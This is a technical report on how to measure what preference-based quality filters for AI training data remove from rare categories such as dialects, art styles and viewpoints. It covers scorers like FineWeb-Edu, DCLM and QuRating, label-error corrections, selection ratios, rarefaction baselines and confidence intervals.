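# Measuring what preference-based quality filters remove from the rare parts of training data

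## Quality filters, preference scores and the rare part of a dataset

Developers of large AI models copy enormous amounts of text and images from the public web, then discard most of it. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens, and an image generator learns from billions of captioned pictures. A quality filter is a rule for choosing which items the model learns from. Many filters give every item a score based on what a person or another model rates as good data.

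Filtering usually yields a better model for the same amount of computation, but it may also remove dialects, subjects, art styles or opinions that were already scarce on the web. A good part of the method for measuring any such loss comes from ecology, where researchers have long used incomplete counts to compare the variety of species in two places.

In this report, the *pool* is the collected data before the filter under study runs, and the *retained set* is the part the filter keeps. A *category* is whatever an audit counts, such as a topic, dialect, region, art style or viewpoint, and is equivalent to a species in ecology. A filter is *preference-based* if its score comes from human or model judgments of what is better, or from examples that someone chose as good.

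### Why developers filter, and how hard

Most text pools start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots collected since 2007. Much of it is menus, boilerplate, gibberish and repeated text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, note that training on such text can harm a model, possibly because hardly anyone later uses the model on anything like it. Developers also filter because they may have only enough compute to train on part of the pool, and they would like that to be the best part.

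That second reason weakens as training compute grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a small random sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Large models trained for long enough did best on the unfiltered sample. For the whole archive, however, they estimate that unfiltered data would start to do better at around 10^30 arithmetic operations at the earliest, and developers currently filter heavily.

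*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) produced DCLM-Baseline, a widely used open dataset, by cutting 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, or 1.6 percent. Mohri and colleagues ran the same pipeline on their sample and recorded what survived. A filter for English text, applied alone, left 28.2 percent of the tokens. The full set of simple rules, which also covers repetition and the absence of common English words, left 13 percent. Removing duplicates and applying the quality score reduced this to 2.1 percent. The quality score keeps the top 10 percent of the documents that reach it, a share measured in documents rather than tokens. More recent pipelines look similar. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, used rules and a language filter to cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion before applying any quality score.

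In an audit, the pool for a quality score is therefore the text that reaches the score, which is already a small and mostly English part of the web. If the language filter has already removed a dialect, an auditor who compares the final dataset with raw Common Crawl will wrongly attribute that loss to the quality score.

### Where the scores come from

The oldest approach scores a document by its resemblance to a reference corpus. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-3. It trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and a collection of web pages called WebText from raw Common Crawl, then favoured the Common Crawl pages that most resembled the reference text, while keeping some that scored poorly. DCLM-Baseline uses the same principle with different examples. Li and colleagues trained a small, fast classifier on about 400,000 documents.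 Half were random web text. The other half, used as examples of good text, came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, and from high-scoring posts on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that this standard of quality is closer to a helpful answer than to an encyclopedia entry. Li and colleagues chose these examples because they produced better models, which averaged 41.0 across 22 tasks, against 35.7 with Wikipedia as the reference.

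A second approach is to have a language model rate pages directly. To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. The prompt adds points one at a time, with the third given if the page "introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula". It focuses on school-age material to avoid automatically favoring highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the ratings and used it to score the full 15 trillion tokens. Pages scoring 3 or above contained 1.3 trillion tokens. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the prompt for other languages, adding only a note on the language.

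Such a rating may reflect a page's format as well as its educational value. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) used a language model to recast 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's format while keeping their information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across this and two similar classifiers, reformatting alone moved between 5 and 7 percent of the pages across the threshold of 3. Human raters using the same prompt scored documents 0.77 points lower than the language model on average, but the researchers had picked these 100 documents for their large score changes, so the typical gap may be smaller.

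Image datasets mostly filter by the similarity between a picture and its caption. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, turns an image and a text into two vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them indicates how well they match. *LAION-400M* (2021) dropped every pair below 0.3, a threshold chosen by looking at examples. *LAION-5B* (2022) used a cut-off of 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for the rest. This reduced about 50 billion pairs, by the count in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), to 5.85 billion. The score's coverage is limited by CLIP's training data, which *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives as some 400 million pairs found through roughly 500,000 search queries. An accurate caption for something outside that range may still get a low score.

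Other image filters, such as the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, score images for beauty. The predictor was trained on people's ratings of pictures and estimates how much people would like a new one. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that about 1.2 billion images score 4.5 or more, but only about 625,000 score 6.5 or more. Researchers commonly use this smaller subset to fine-tune image generators.

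Developers use reward models in a similar way in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. A reward model learns from comparisons between two answers to the same request. Developers can then generate several answers to each request, keep those with the highest reward and train on them. The pool they filter is text that a model wrote.

These scores differ in whose preferences they reflect. Beauty predictors are based on preferences that people stated, as are reward models trained on human comparisons. *CritiQ* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2025) also uses stated preferences. Experts compared 25 to 30 pairs of texts per subject, and language models worked out criteria that reproduced the experts' choices, then applied them to 25,000 further pairs. FineWeb-Edu is based on the judgments a language model stated in answer to a researcher's question. The GPT-3 and DCLM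 classifiers are based only on a choice of good examples, and nobody compared two documents from the pool. Preferences still affect these classifiers indirectly, through votes. WebText consists of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 "karma", Reddit's tally of votes, and votes also determined which answers went into DCLM's reference set. CLIP is a marginal case because its training pairs provide a standard for matching images with text, but nobody expressed a preference.

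Quality scores do not all estimate one fixed property. On one Common Crawl snapshot, *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the 1,000 web domains that contributed most to the FineWeb-Edu classifier's selections with the 1,000 for a DCLM-type classifier, and only 368 appeared on both lists. A filter that agrees more closely with human judgments also doesn't necessarily produce a better model. Li and colleagues had 16 AI researchers and students label about 500 documents as worth keeping or not. The filter that agreed with them best ranked a good document above a bad one about 82 percent of the time, yet it produced a worse model than a classifier that did so about 73 percent of the time. An audit therefore has to name the scorer, because its findings hold only for that scorer.

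### From comparisons to a sample: QuRating

The path from judgments to a retained set is easiest to follow in *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed GPT-3.5 two excerpts of at most 512 tokens each and asked which had more of a given quality. The four qualities were writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader would need. Comparing documents was more reliable than grading them. When the researchers ranked ten documents by style themselves, GPT-3.5's pairwise choices had a correlation of 0.79 with their ranking, against 0.61 when it graded each document from 1 to 10. They collected judgments on 250,000 pairs per quality, asking about each pair repeatedly and in both orders because the model tended to choose the text in one position. They took the share of replies that chose text B over text A as the model's confidence that B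 had more of the quality.

The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns these comparisons into one score s per text:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_B − s_A)))

Equal scores give even odds. If B's score is higher by 1, B has a 73 percent chance of winning, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95 percent. The odds depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them. Wettig and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters to predict s from the text alone, adjusting it until the formula reproduced the judge's confidence as closely as possible. On new pairs where the judge had been confident, the model picked the same winner more than 93 percent of the time. It could then score 260 billion tokens of text, nearly all of which had not been shown to a judge.

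The formula gives every text a single score, so a text that half the judges love and half hate scores near the middle, close to one that everybody finds passable.

With scores in hand, there are two ways to select. One is to rank the documents and keep the top k. The other is to draw them at random without replacement, giving each document at every draw a chance proportional to

exp(s / τ)

where τ is the temperature. The ratio of two documents' chances is exp((s_1 − s_2) / τ), so the temperature sets how much a given lead in score is worth. Take scores with a standard deviation of 1, as in QuRating, and compare a document one deviation above the mean with one that is one below. At τ = 2 the first is 2.7 times as likely to come up in a draw, and at τ = 1 it is 7.4 times as likely. At τ = 0.1 the ratio is nearly half a billion. As τ approaches zero, the higher score always wins and sampling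 becomes top-k selection. As τ grows without bound, every ratio approaches 1, the scores stop mattering and the result is a random subset of the pool.

The choice between ranking and sampling strongly affects which documents survive. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the filter keeps 10 percent of a large pool. Under sampling, a document with score s survives with probability 1 − exp(−c · exp(s/τ)), where c is the constant that brings the total to 10 percent. At τ = 2, this keeps about 14 percent of documents one standard deviation above the mean, 9 percent of average ones, and between 5 and 6 percent of those one standard deviation below. Ranking keeps none of these documents, because its cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. A category of uniformly average documents would therefore keep nearly its original share of the data under sampling but be removed entirely under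 ranking. When Wettig and colleagues checked topics and social roles, ranking (top-k selection) skewed the result far more than sampling did, and models trained on the sampled data performed more evenly across tasks.

The training experiments held the shares of the large sources (Wikipedia, books, code and so on) fixed and selected by score only within each source. Applying the same scores to the whole corpus would give different losses.

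The sampling rule also connects data filtering to the reward models used in post-training. Wettig and colleagues show that, for a large enough corpus, training on documents sampled this way approximates training on everything and then using reinforcement learning to steer the model towards high-scoring text. The sampling temperature corresponds to the penalty that keeps the steered model close to the original.

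### Two meanings of "tail"

People who work on training data use "tail" for two different things. Penedo and colleagues use "the long tail of data quality" to mean bad documents. Here, *tail* means the many categories that each make up a very small share of the pool, whatever their scores. A preference score does not measure rarity, but some critics of filtering implicitly treat the two tails as the same material.

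The arithmetic of reference-corpus classifiers makes this plain. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier of this kind would give a document the score p_ref / (p_ref + p_pool), where the two terms are the document's probability in the reference set and in the pool. What counts is the ratio between them. Imagine that texts on beekeeping and posts on car repair each make up one document in 10,000 of the pool. If beekeeping accounts for one in 1,000 of the reference set, its texts score about 0.91. If car repair accounts for one in 100,000, its posts score about 0.09. Both are equally rare in the pool, and the filter favours one and all but deletes the other. (Real classifiers work from words or embeddings, so a rare kind of text will presumably also take on some of the score of whatever common text it resembles.)

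QuRating's prompts can also either raise or lower the scores of rare material. The question about facts and trivia includes an instruction for the judge to prefer "obscure trivia over more common knowledge", which should raise the scores of texts on obscure subjects. Wettig and colleagues tested their educational-value prompt on documents they considered clearly good or clearly bad, and the bad ones included ten niche Wikipedia articles. An article on a minor fictional kingdom could plausibly rank high for facts and trivia but low for educational value.

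A filter harms rare categories, beyond what any cut of the same size would do, only where those categories also score low. Whether they do depends on the scorer, the pool and the categories, so it has to be measured rather than inferred from the filter's design.

Not everything rare is worth keeping. Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots, starting from the newest. This removed about 90 percent of one snapshot from 2013, because the same text appeared in later crawls. A model trained on the remaining tenth performed worse than one trained on the removed text. The remaining text held more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted pages. Text that appears in no later crawl is not quite the same as a rare category, but rare categories can also contain worthless text. Strings of random letters are extremely rare, for example,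 so a measure based only on distinctness would count the removal of a million of them as a severe loss. Before counting anything, an auditor needs categories that somebody would mind losing and a way to keep spam and errors out of them.

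## Choosing what to count: concepts, styles and viewpoints

An audit divides the pool into categories and counts the items in each before and after filtering. The choice of categories doesn't affect what the filter removes, but it can make the loss look entirely different. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* reports the scores that the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor gave to 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more. The Asian Art department supplied 60 of these, more than any other department, and its images reached that score at nearly three times the museum's average rate. An auditor counting by department would conclude that the predictor favours Asian art. But all 177 were by Western or Japanese artists, so counting by country would show that a cutoff of 6.5 removes all of the department's Chinese, Korean and Indian works.

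Both counts are correct, so the purpose of the audit has to decide between them. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) found about 80 different measures of diversity in 188 papers, which rarely justified their choice of measure. Estève and colleagues argue that the reason for wanting diversity should decide how to measure it. The categories should be subjects if the worry is that a model won't know about rare diseases, and dialects if the worry is that it will misread how some people write.

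The auditor also has to choose a unit to count. *Measuring Data* (Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues, 2022) lists characters, words, sentences and whole images among the possibilities. A filter that keeps a region's short news items and drops its long essays could retain most of the region's documents but lose most of its words.

### Labels that come with the data

The easiest categories to use are those already attached to the items. Every web page has an address, which the auditor can read without error, but there are far too many addresses. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl contained 18,500 web domains with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million with fewer.

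Country endings such as .uk make broader categories, but they would have covered only 10 percent of the websites in *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024). The paper instead used self-descriptions, collecting "about" pages from 10.3 million sites and pairing each with another page from the same site for testing filters. Software that recognises place names assigned a country to 63 percent of the sites, and a hand check of 200 pages found the labels 91 percent accurate.

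Lucy and colleagues also extracted the occupations and other roles that people claimed for themselves. They labelled 1,000 sentences by hand and trained a model to pick out only the writer's own roles, because a simple word search would have confused these with mentions of other people, such as customers. The model scored 0.90 on F1, which combines precision (the share of its picks that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds).

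A self-description gives information about the writer that applies regardless of the topic they write about. However, it leaves out writers who have no page about themselves, and people choose what to include on one. Lucy and colleagues did not try to count race or gender, partly because people seldom state them on these pages.

Museum records provide expert labels for images, but museums chose their categories for their own purposes. The Met has a single department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, a grouping that *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* traces to the colonial idea of "primitive art". A count by department can't show a loss confined to Oceania. Web images don't have such records, so the auditor has to run the filter on the museum's collection instead of the pool. This shows which art the filter prefers, but the resulting rates apply only to that collection.

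### Concepts

The simplest way to identify texts on a subject is to search for keyword patterns. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) searched C4, a cleaned English web corpus, for 22 patterns covering words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Anyone can rerun such a search and see exactly why a document matched. But a pattern misses texts that discuss the subject in other words, and it matches other senses of the same word. In image captions, the pattern for "white" as a race presumably also matches many descriptions of white walls and dresses.

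Keywords also miss whatever people consider too ordinary to mention. Captions may describe an Asian woman as "an Asian woman" but a European woman as just "a woman", so the count for Europeans covers only the unusual captions that identify them as European.

A topic taxonomy can cover the whole pool. Wettig and colleagues defined 24 topics, had a large language model assign web pages to them, and revised the definitions where the model was unsure. They then trained a classifier with 140 million parameters to reproduce the labels, which made it practical to label the full sample. The categories have names and written definitions, so a reader can dispute them. But a taxonomy contains only the topics its designers thought of, and they may have had little reason to list the subjects that a filter is most likely to remove.

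Clustering requires no list. An embedding model turns each document into a vector, and an algorithm groups the vectors that lie close together, which can turn up categories that nobody was looking for. When the C4 researchers clustered 100,000 documents that a list of "bad" words had removed, they found clusters on medicine and law as well as pornography. However, someone has to work out what each cluster is about, and what counts as close depends on the embedding model. Wettig and colleagues compared 24 clusters with their own topic and format labels using normalized mutual information, which is 0 when one labelling gives no information about the other and 1 when it determines the other. The clusters scored 0.46 against topic but only 0.13 against format (tutorial, news article, forum thread and so on). The scores barely changed with 576 clusters. An audit based on such clusters could therefore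 miss the loss of a whole format.

### Styles

Style needs its own categories because a document's subject predicts it poorly. Wettig and colleagues also defined 24 formats, whose normalized mutual information with the topics was only about 0.10. A filter could keep every topic at the same rate while removing most personal blogs.

In art, style and subject overlap more. The commonly used research version of WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia, has 81,444 images labeled with 27 styles and 10 genres. Realist and Impressionist painters produced many landscapes and portraits. If a filter keeps landscapes at a higher rate, a count by style will show that it favors Realism, even if brushwork has no effect on its scores. To separate the effect of style from that of subject, the auditor has to compare styles within one genre.

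Dialect is harder to label than format. For C4, researchers used a model trained on 60 million geolocated tweets to associate words with the racial make-up of the neighbourhoods where they were tweeted. The model estimates the probability that a text belongs to each of four groups, including African American English, and the researchers assigned each text to the most probable group. They measured dialect because they considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to determine who wrote each text.

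A detector trained on tweets may do badly on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied the same detector to C4 and asked three native speakers of African American Language to check a sample of what it found. The speakers saw features of the dialect in 45 percent of the texts to which the detector gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23 percent of those to which it gave 0.9 or more. Raising the threshold, the usual way to make a detector more reliable, would therefore have made this one worse. Many of the false detections were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as "Lil Wayne".

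### Viewpoints

Viewpoints are harder to count than concepts or styles, because a text can mention a group or an opinion without speaking for it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, point out that web text rarely comes with its author's identity, and that text about a group is at least as likely to come from outsiders as from members. If a filter kept articles about blind people but dropped posts written by them, a keyword count might not show the loss. Wang and colleagues suspect that models already learn too much from outsiders. When they asked GPT-4 for thoughts on immigration from the perspective of a person with impaired vision, its answer mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

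Classifiers can also miscount opinions. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes how they can misread a text that quotes a hateful claim to rebut it as one that makes the claim. An auditor using such a classifier would count an argument against a view as an example of it.

A text can contain features of a dialect without being written by a native speaker. Among the filtered C4 texts in which Deas and colleagues' annotators found features of African American dialect, they judged 51 percent unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human, and others were corporate marketing.

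Language models can now label a document's stance directly. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) does this for eight policy issues. On each issue, a document can support a position, oppose it or do neither. This handles texts with several views better than a single left–right label would. But one document can then fall into several categories, so an auditor who wants shares that add up to 100 percent has to count document–issue pairs rather than documents.

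The model's stance labels had an average precision of 77 percent and a recall of 88 percent against human labels, but the humans did not always agree with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two annotators scored 0.89 on environmental protection and 0.48 on restrictive financial policy. Issues like restrictive financial policy may not have a correct label.

Ceron and colleagues also sorted documents into left, right and neutral. The neutral category contained mostly non-political texts but also centrist ones, so counting these three categories would not show a loss of centrist opinion. On news articles, the classifier found 75 percent of right-leaning texts but only 59 percent of left-leaning ones. The researchers checked the overall lean of the web corpora separately, using the known leanings of the news outlets in them. This check is crude, because outlets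 publish more than one view, but it doesn't share the classifier's errors.

The choice of labelling model and prompt can change the conclusion. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time. The risk was as low as 5 percent for detecting humour and above 65 percent for ideology and framing with some models. A researcher could produce a statistically significant effect for 94 percent of the hypotheses that had no true effect by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt. Newer models should make fewer errors, but an auditor should still settle on the model and prompt before looking at what the filter kept.

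### How fine to make the categories

Coarse categories can hide losses. Wettig and colleagues wanted each category to hold a reasonable share of the web, so they merged the rarer ones. "Industrial" covers manufacturing, mining, agriculture and utilities, and recipes count as tutorials. This suited their goal of rebalancing large parts of a dataset, but an audit that uses these categories can't measure much of the tail separately. Suppose a topic has 10,000 documents, 100 of them about beekeeping. If a filter deletes all 100 and keeps 10 percent of the others, the topic's retention rate (the share of its documents that survive) is 9.9 percent, compared with 10 percent if the filter had kept beekeeping documents at the same rate as the rest.

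Very fine categories have the opposite problem. The Met's records list 37,878 distinct mediums, with an average of fewer than seven images each, and count "watercolor" and "watercolor on paper" separately. The researchers had to merge similar mediums by hand before they could describe the highest-scoring images. Small categories can also disappear by chance. If a filter keeps a tenth of the pool, a random selection of the same size would have about a 12 percent chance (0.9^20) of keeping nothing from a category of 20 items. Among 1,000 such categories, about 120 would disappear even if the filter had no bias.

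A ratio alone doesn't show which categories are too small. In the captions of LAION-Aesthetics images, the patterns for "white" and "Latino" were equally underrepresented above the 6.5 threshold, each scoring −0.95, but one score was based on 9,617 images and the other on 26.

It is usually best to use the finest labels available, arrange the categories in a hierarchy, and report each branch at the finest level that has enough items. Lucy and colleagues, for example, compared only the 780 roles that appeared at least 1,000 times. The auditor should choose the minimum number of items before seeing the results, since otherwise it is easy to hide a loss by merging categories. Some measures avoid categories by comparing items directly, but they depend on how similarity is measured.

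### When the labels are wrong

Label errors do the most damage in rare categories. Suppose a dialect makes up 0.1 percent of a pool of one million texts, and a filter keeps 1 percent of the dialect's texts and 10 percent of everything else. A detector finds 80 percent of the dialect's texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others.

| Texts the detector flags | In the pool | Kept by the filter | Retention rate |
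|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,990 | 999 | 10% |
| Total | 10,790 | 1,007 | 9.3% |

Only about 7 percent of the flagged texts are actually in the dialect. The filter has removed 99 percent of the dialect, but the auditor measures a retention rate of 9.3 percent for the flagged texts, against 10 percent for the whole pool, and will probably conclude that the filter treats the dialect much like anything else.

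Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, give the general formula. If a category makes up a share x of the data, and a detector has recall r and false positive rate f (the share of other items it wrongly flags), then

precision = x·r / (x·r + (1 − x)·f)

When x is small, the second term in the denominator dominates unless f is smaller still. Developers often test detectors on balanced data, where this problem doesn't show. Caswell and colleagues built language detectors with average F1 scores above 90 percent, but when they ran such a detector on the web, only about 5 percent of the text it collected for many rarer languages was in the right language. Half of the supposed Oromo corpus consisted of English sentences that repeated the word "essay", which shares letter sequences with common Oromo words. In a milder example from *GlotLID* (2023), a language makes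 up 1 percent of the data, and a 1 percent false positive rate leaves a corpus that is half noise.

False positives can also create an apparent loss. Deas and colleagues' detector often flagged lists of search terms, which a quality filter is likely to remove. If the filter in the example kept 10 percent of the genuine dialect texts but only 1 percent of the wrongly flagged ones, the measured rate would be 1.7 percent. The audit would show a severe loss of the dialect, even though the filter had treated it like the rest of the pool.

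### Checking and correcting labels

The standard correction works backwards from the error rates. If a detector flags a measured share m of the data, then

true share = (m − f) / (r − f)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's use of the formula to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. In the dialect example, the detector flags 1.079 percent of the pool and 1.0079 percent of the retained set. The formula corrects these to 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent, or 1,000 texts and 10 texts, which gives the true retention rate of 1 percent.

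The correction can be large even for common categories. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model found signs of mental ill health in 29.4 percent of UK police incident logs, and a correction based on human review reduced this to 22.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 19.4 to 26.7. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, applies the formula above and resamples both the hand-labelled answers and the data, so its margins of error include the uncertainty in r and f.

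For rare categories, this uncertainty can make the corrected retention rate unusable. If the auditor in the dialect example estimates f at 0.95 percent instead of 1 percent, the corrected rate is 4.5 percent. At 1.01 percent, the corrected count of dialect texts in the retained set is negative. Estimating f to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 150,000 hand-labelled texts. The false positive rate may also differ between the pool and the retained set, because the filter changes which other texts the detector could mistake for dialect.

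Checking the flagged texts by hand takes much less work. A random 2,000 of the 10,790 flagged in the pool would contain about 148 genuine ones, which implies about 800 among all those flagged. Checking all 1,007 flagged texts in the retained set would turn up 8. This takes about 3,000 labels in total. Even allowing for chance in so small a count, the retention rate is clearly far below 10 percent. The auditor has to check both sets because precision falls from 7 percent in the pool to under 1 percent after filtering.

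Individual labels need checking even when the total is accurate. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested the language model Zephyr on a set of tweets of which 43.0 percent were hateful, and it labelled exactly 43.0 percent as hateful. It had missed 32 percent of the hateful tweets and flagged 24 percent of the others, but these errors cancelled out in the total. They would no longer cancel out if a filter changed the share of hateful tweets. If the true share fell to 20 percent and the error rates stayed the same, Zephyr would label about 33 percent as hateful.

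Hand-checking the flagged texts doesn't measure how many the detector missed. The missed texts don't bias the retention rate if the detector misses the same share of kept and dropped texts, because recall then cancels out. These shares are likely to differ if the same model both labels and filters the data. Suppose a model recognises only the half of a dialect's texts that are closest to standard English, keeps 10 percent of those, and rejects all the rest. Its own labels will give a retention rate of 10 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent. Separate labelling and filtering models may also fail to recognise the same examples if they are built on the same embeddings. For example, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor uses CLIP embeddings, so CLIP is a poor choice for labelling art styles in an audit of the predictor.

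The filter's scores can still help the auditor decide what to check. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest use scores from the models that enforce the platform's rules to choose which posts to label, so that the sample contains more of the rare violations. They never use the scores as labels. They weight each post by the inverse of its chance of selection so that the oversampling doesn't distort the estimate.

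## Comparing the data before and after: retention rates and the random cut

Once the items have labels, the auditor counts each category twice, in the pool and in the retained set. Let N_i and n_i be the two counts for category i, and N and n the totals for the whole pool and the whole retained set. Then

retention rate = n_i / N_i

selection ratio = (n_i / N_i) / (n / N)

The selection ratio is a category's retention rate divided by the overall retention rate, so a ratio of 1 means the category lost the same proportion of its texts as the data as a whole. Multiplying a category's old share of the data by its selection ratio gives its new share. The filter in the last section kept 1 percent of a dialect's texts and about 10 percent of the whole pool, so the dialect's selection ratio is about 0.1 and its share falls from 0.1 percent to about 0.01 percent.

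N_i has to include every item of the category in the pool. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters that remove harmful text. They report that, among sentences flagged by at least one of the four, a blocklist of sexual terms flagged 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates show which filter catches the flagged sentences, but because they leave out sentences that no filter flagged, they don't show how likely a mention of transgender people is to survive.

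### The same ratio under other names

Several audits report pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were unrelated. For a category and survival it is

PMI = log [ P(category and kept) / (P(category) × P(kept)) ]

In counts, the fraction is (n_i / N) / ((N_i / N) × (n / N)), which simplifies to the selection ratio. PMI is therefore the logarithm of the selection ratio, and a negative value means the category's share has shrunk. Converting PMI back to the ratio requires the base of the logarithm. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* gives a PMI of −0.95 for captions matching "white" or "Latino", which is a ratio of 0.39 with natural logarithms and 0.52 with base 2.

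The sign of PMI also depends on whether it is calculated for inclusion or removal. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* uses inclusion, while *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* uses removal, so a high value means a category was kept more often than average in the first audit but removed more often than average in the second. PMI with inclusion is minus infinity for a category with no survivors, because it takes the logarithm of zero, so these categories need a plain count instead. For example, no caption above the 6.5 aesthetics threshold matched "non-binary".

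Ecologists use the same ratio to study what animals eat. *Analyzing Foraging and Habitat Use Through Selection Functions* (McDonald, Manly and Raley, 1990) compares the food animals used with the food available to them. In its data on tree swallows, insects 2 mm long made up 20 percent of the available prey but only 6.7 percent of what the birds caught, a selection ratio of 0.33. For 7 mm insects the ratio was 2.8.

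McDonald and colleagues also point out that leaving out a food that is plentiful but seldom eaten does not change the comparison between two other foods. Spam is the equivalent in web data. Suppose half of a pool is spam, and a filter removes all of it and keeps 20 percent of the rest, which is 10 percent of the whole pool. A dialect with a retention rate of 10 percent then has a seemingly harmless selection ratio of 1, even though the filter kept other genuine text at twice that rate. The auditor can avoid this by removing spam before counting, or by comparing the dialect with a named reference category instead of the whole pool.

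### The random cut as a baseline

Any large cut removes rare categories, even if it ignores content. The 177 Met images that scored above 6.5 could not have covered more than 177 of the museum's 37,878 mediums, whatever the predictor favoured. The number of categories lost is therefore informative only when compared with the number lost in a random cut, which keeps the same number of items but chooses them at random from the pool.

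If a random cut keeps a fraction f of a large pool, a category with N_i items loses all of them with probability about (1 − f)^N_i. For a category of 20 items, this probability is 12 percent when the cut keeps a tenth of the pool, as in the last section, and 82 percent when it keeps a hundredth. The probability falls below 5 percent only if the category has at least 29 items when the cut keeps a tenth, or 299 when it keeps a hundredth.

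Adding up 1 − (1 − f)^N_i over all categories gives the number of categories that should survive a random cut. Ecologists call this rarefaction and use it to compare surveys of different sizes. Colwell (2012) describes it as estimating the expected number of species, and its variance, in a smaller random sample. Standard software does the sum exactly. According to *Rarefaction Species Richness*, in the documentation for the ecology package vegan, the method works only with genuine counts of individuals, so an auditor should not use it on percentages or on counts corrected for label errors.

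The random cut has to keep the same amount of data as the filter, measured in the unit the auditor counts. A filter that prefers long documents might keep 10 percent of the tokens but only 5 percent of the documents. A random cut to the same number of tokens would keep about 10 percent of the documents. A typical category would then keep half as many documents under the filter as under the random cut, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the filter disfavors that category, when it lost the same proportion of documents as the corpus overall. QuRating avoids this problem because every item in its corpus is 1,024 tokens long. Wettig and colleagues also gave their random baseline the same mix of sources as the filtered data, to separate the effect of the scores from that of a different mix.

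### How much could be chance

If the auditor has labelled the entire pool correctly, the retention rates are exact for that pool. Confidence intervals are still useful for judging whether the filter would treat the category the same way in another crawl. They are essential if the auditor has labelled only a sample.

For a category with m items, a measured retention rate p and z = 1.96, the 95 percent Wilson interval is

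[ p + z²/2m ± z × √( p(1 − p)/m + z²/4m² ) ] / (1 + z²/m)

Unlike the simpler textbook interval, the Wilson interval still works when a filter removes every item in a category. If the filter keeps none of 20 items, the interval runs from 0 to 16 percent, so a true retention rate of 10 percent remains plausible. If it keeps none of 35, the upper limit falls just below 10 percent. A category therefore needs at least 35 items for an auditor to distinguish total loss from a random cut that keeps a tenth of the data, and smaller categories need to be merged with a neighbouring one. Stranisci and colleagues set their minimum at 50 sentences, which excluded seven of the 17 world regions they had planned to compare.

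To compare two categories, the auditor needs an interval for the ratio of their rates. *Who's in and who's out?* gives the counts for a filter that keeps the 30 percent of image–caption pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. Of 2,444 images that CLIP's own embeddings group with photographs of women, 608 passed (24.9 percent). Of 3,070 grouped with photographs of men, 847 passed (27.6 percent). The Wilson intervals are 23.2 to 26.6 and 26.0 to 29.2 percent. They overlap slightly, which readers often take to mean that there is no real difference. But the ratio of the rates is 0.90. The standard error of its logarithm is

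√( (1 − p_1)/x_1 + (1 − p_2)/x_2 )

where x_1 and x_2 are the numbers of survivors. This gives an interval for the ratio of 0.82 to 0.99. A difference this large would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time, if the images are independent of one another.

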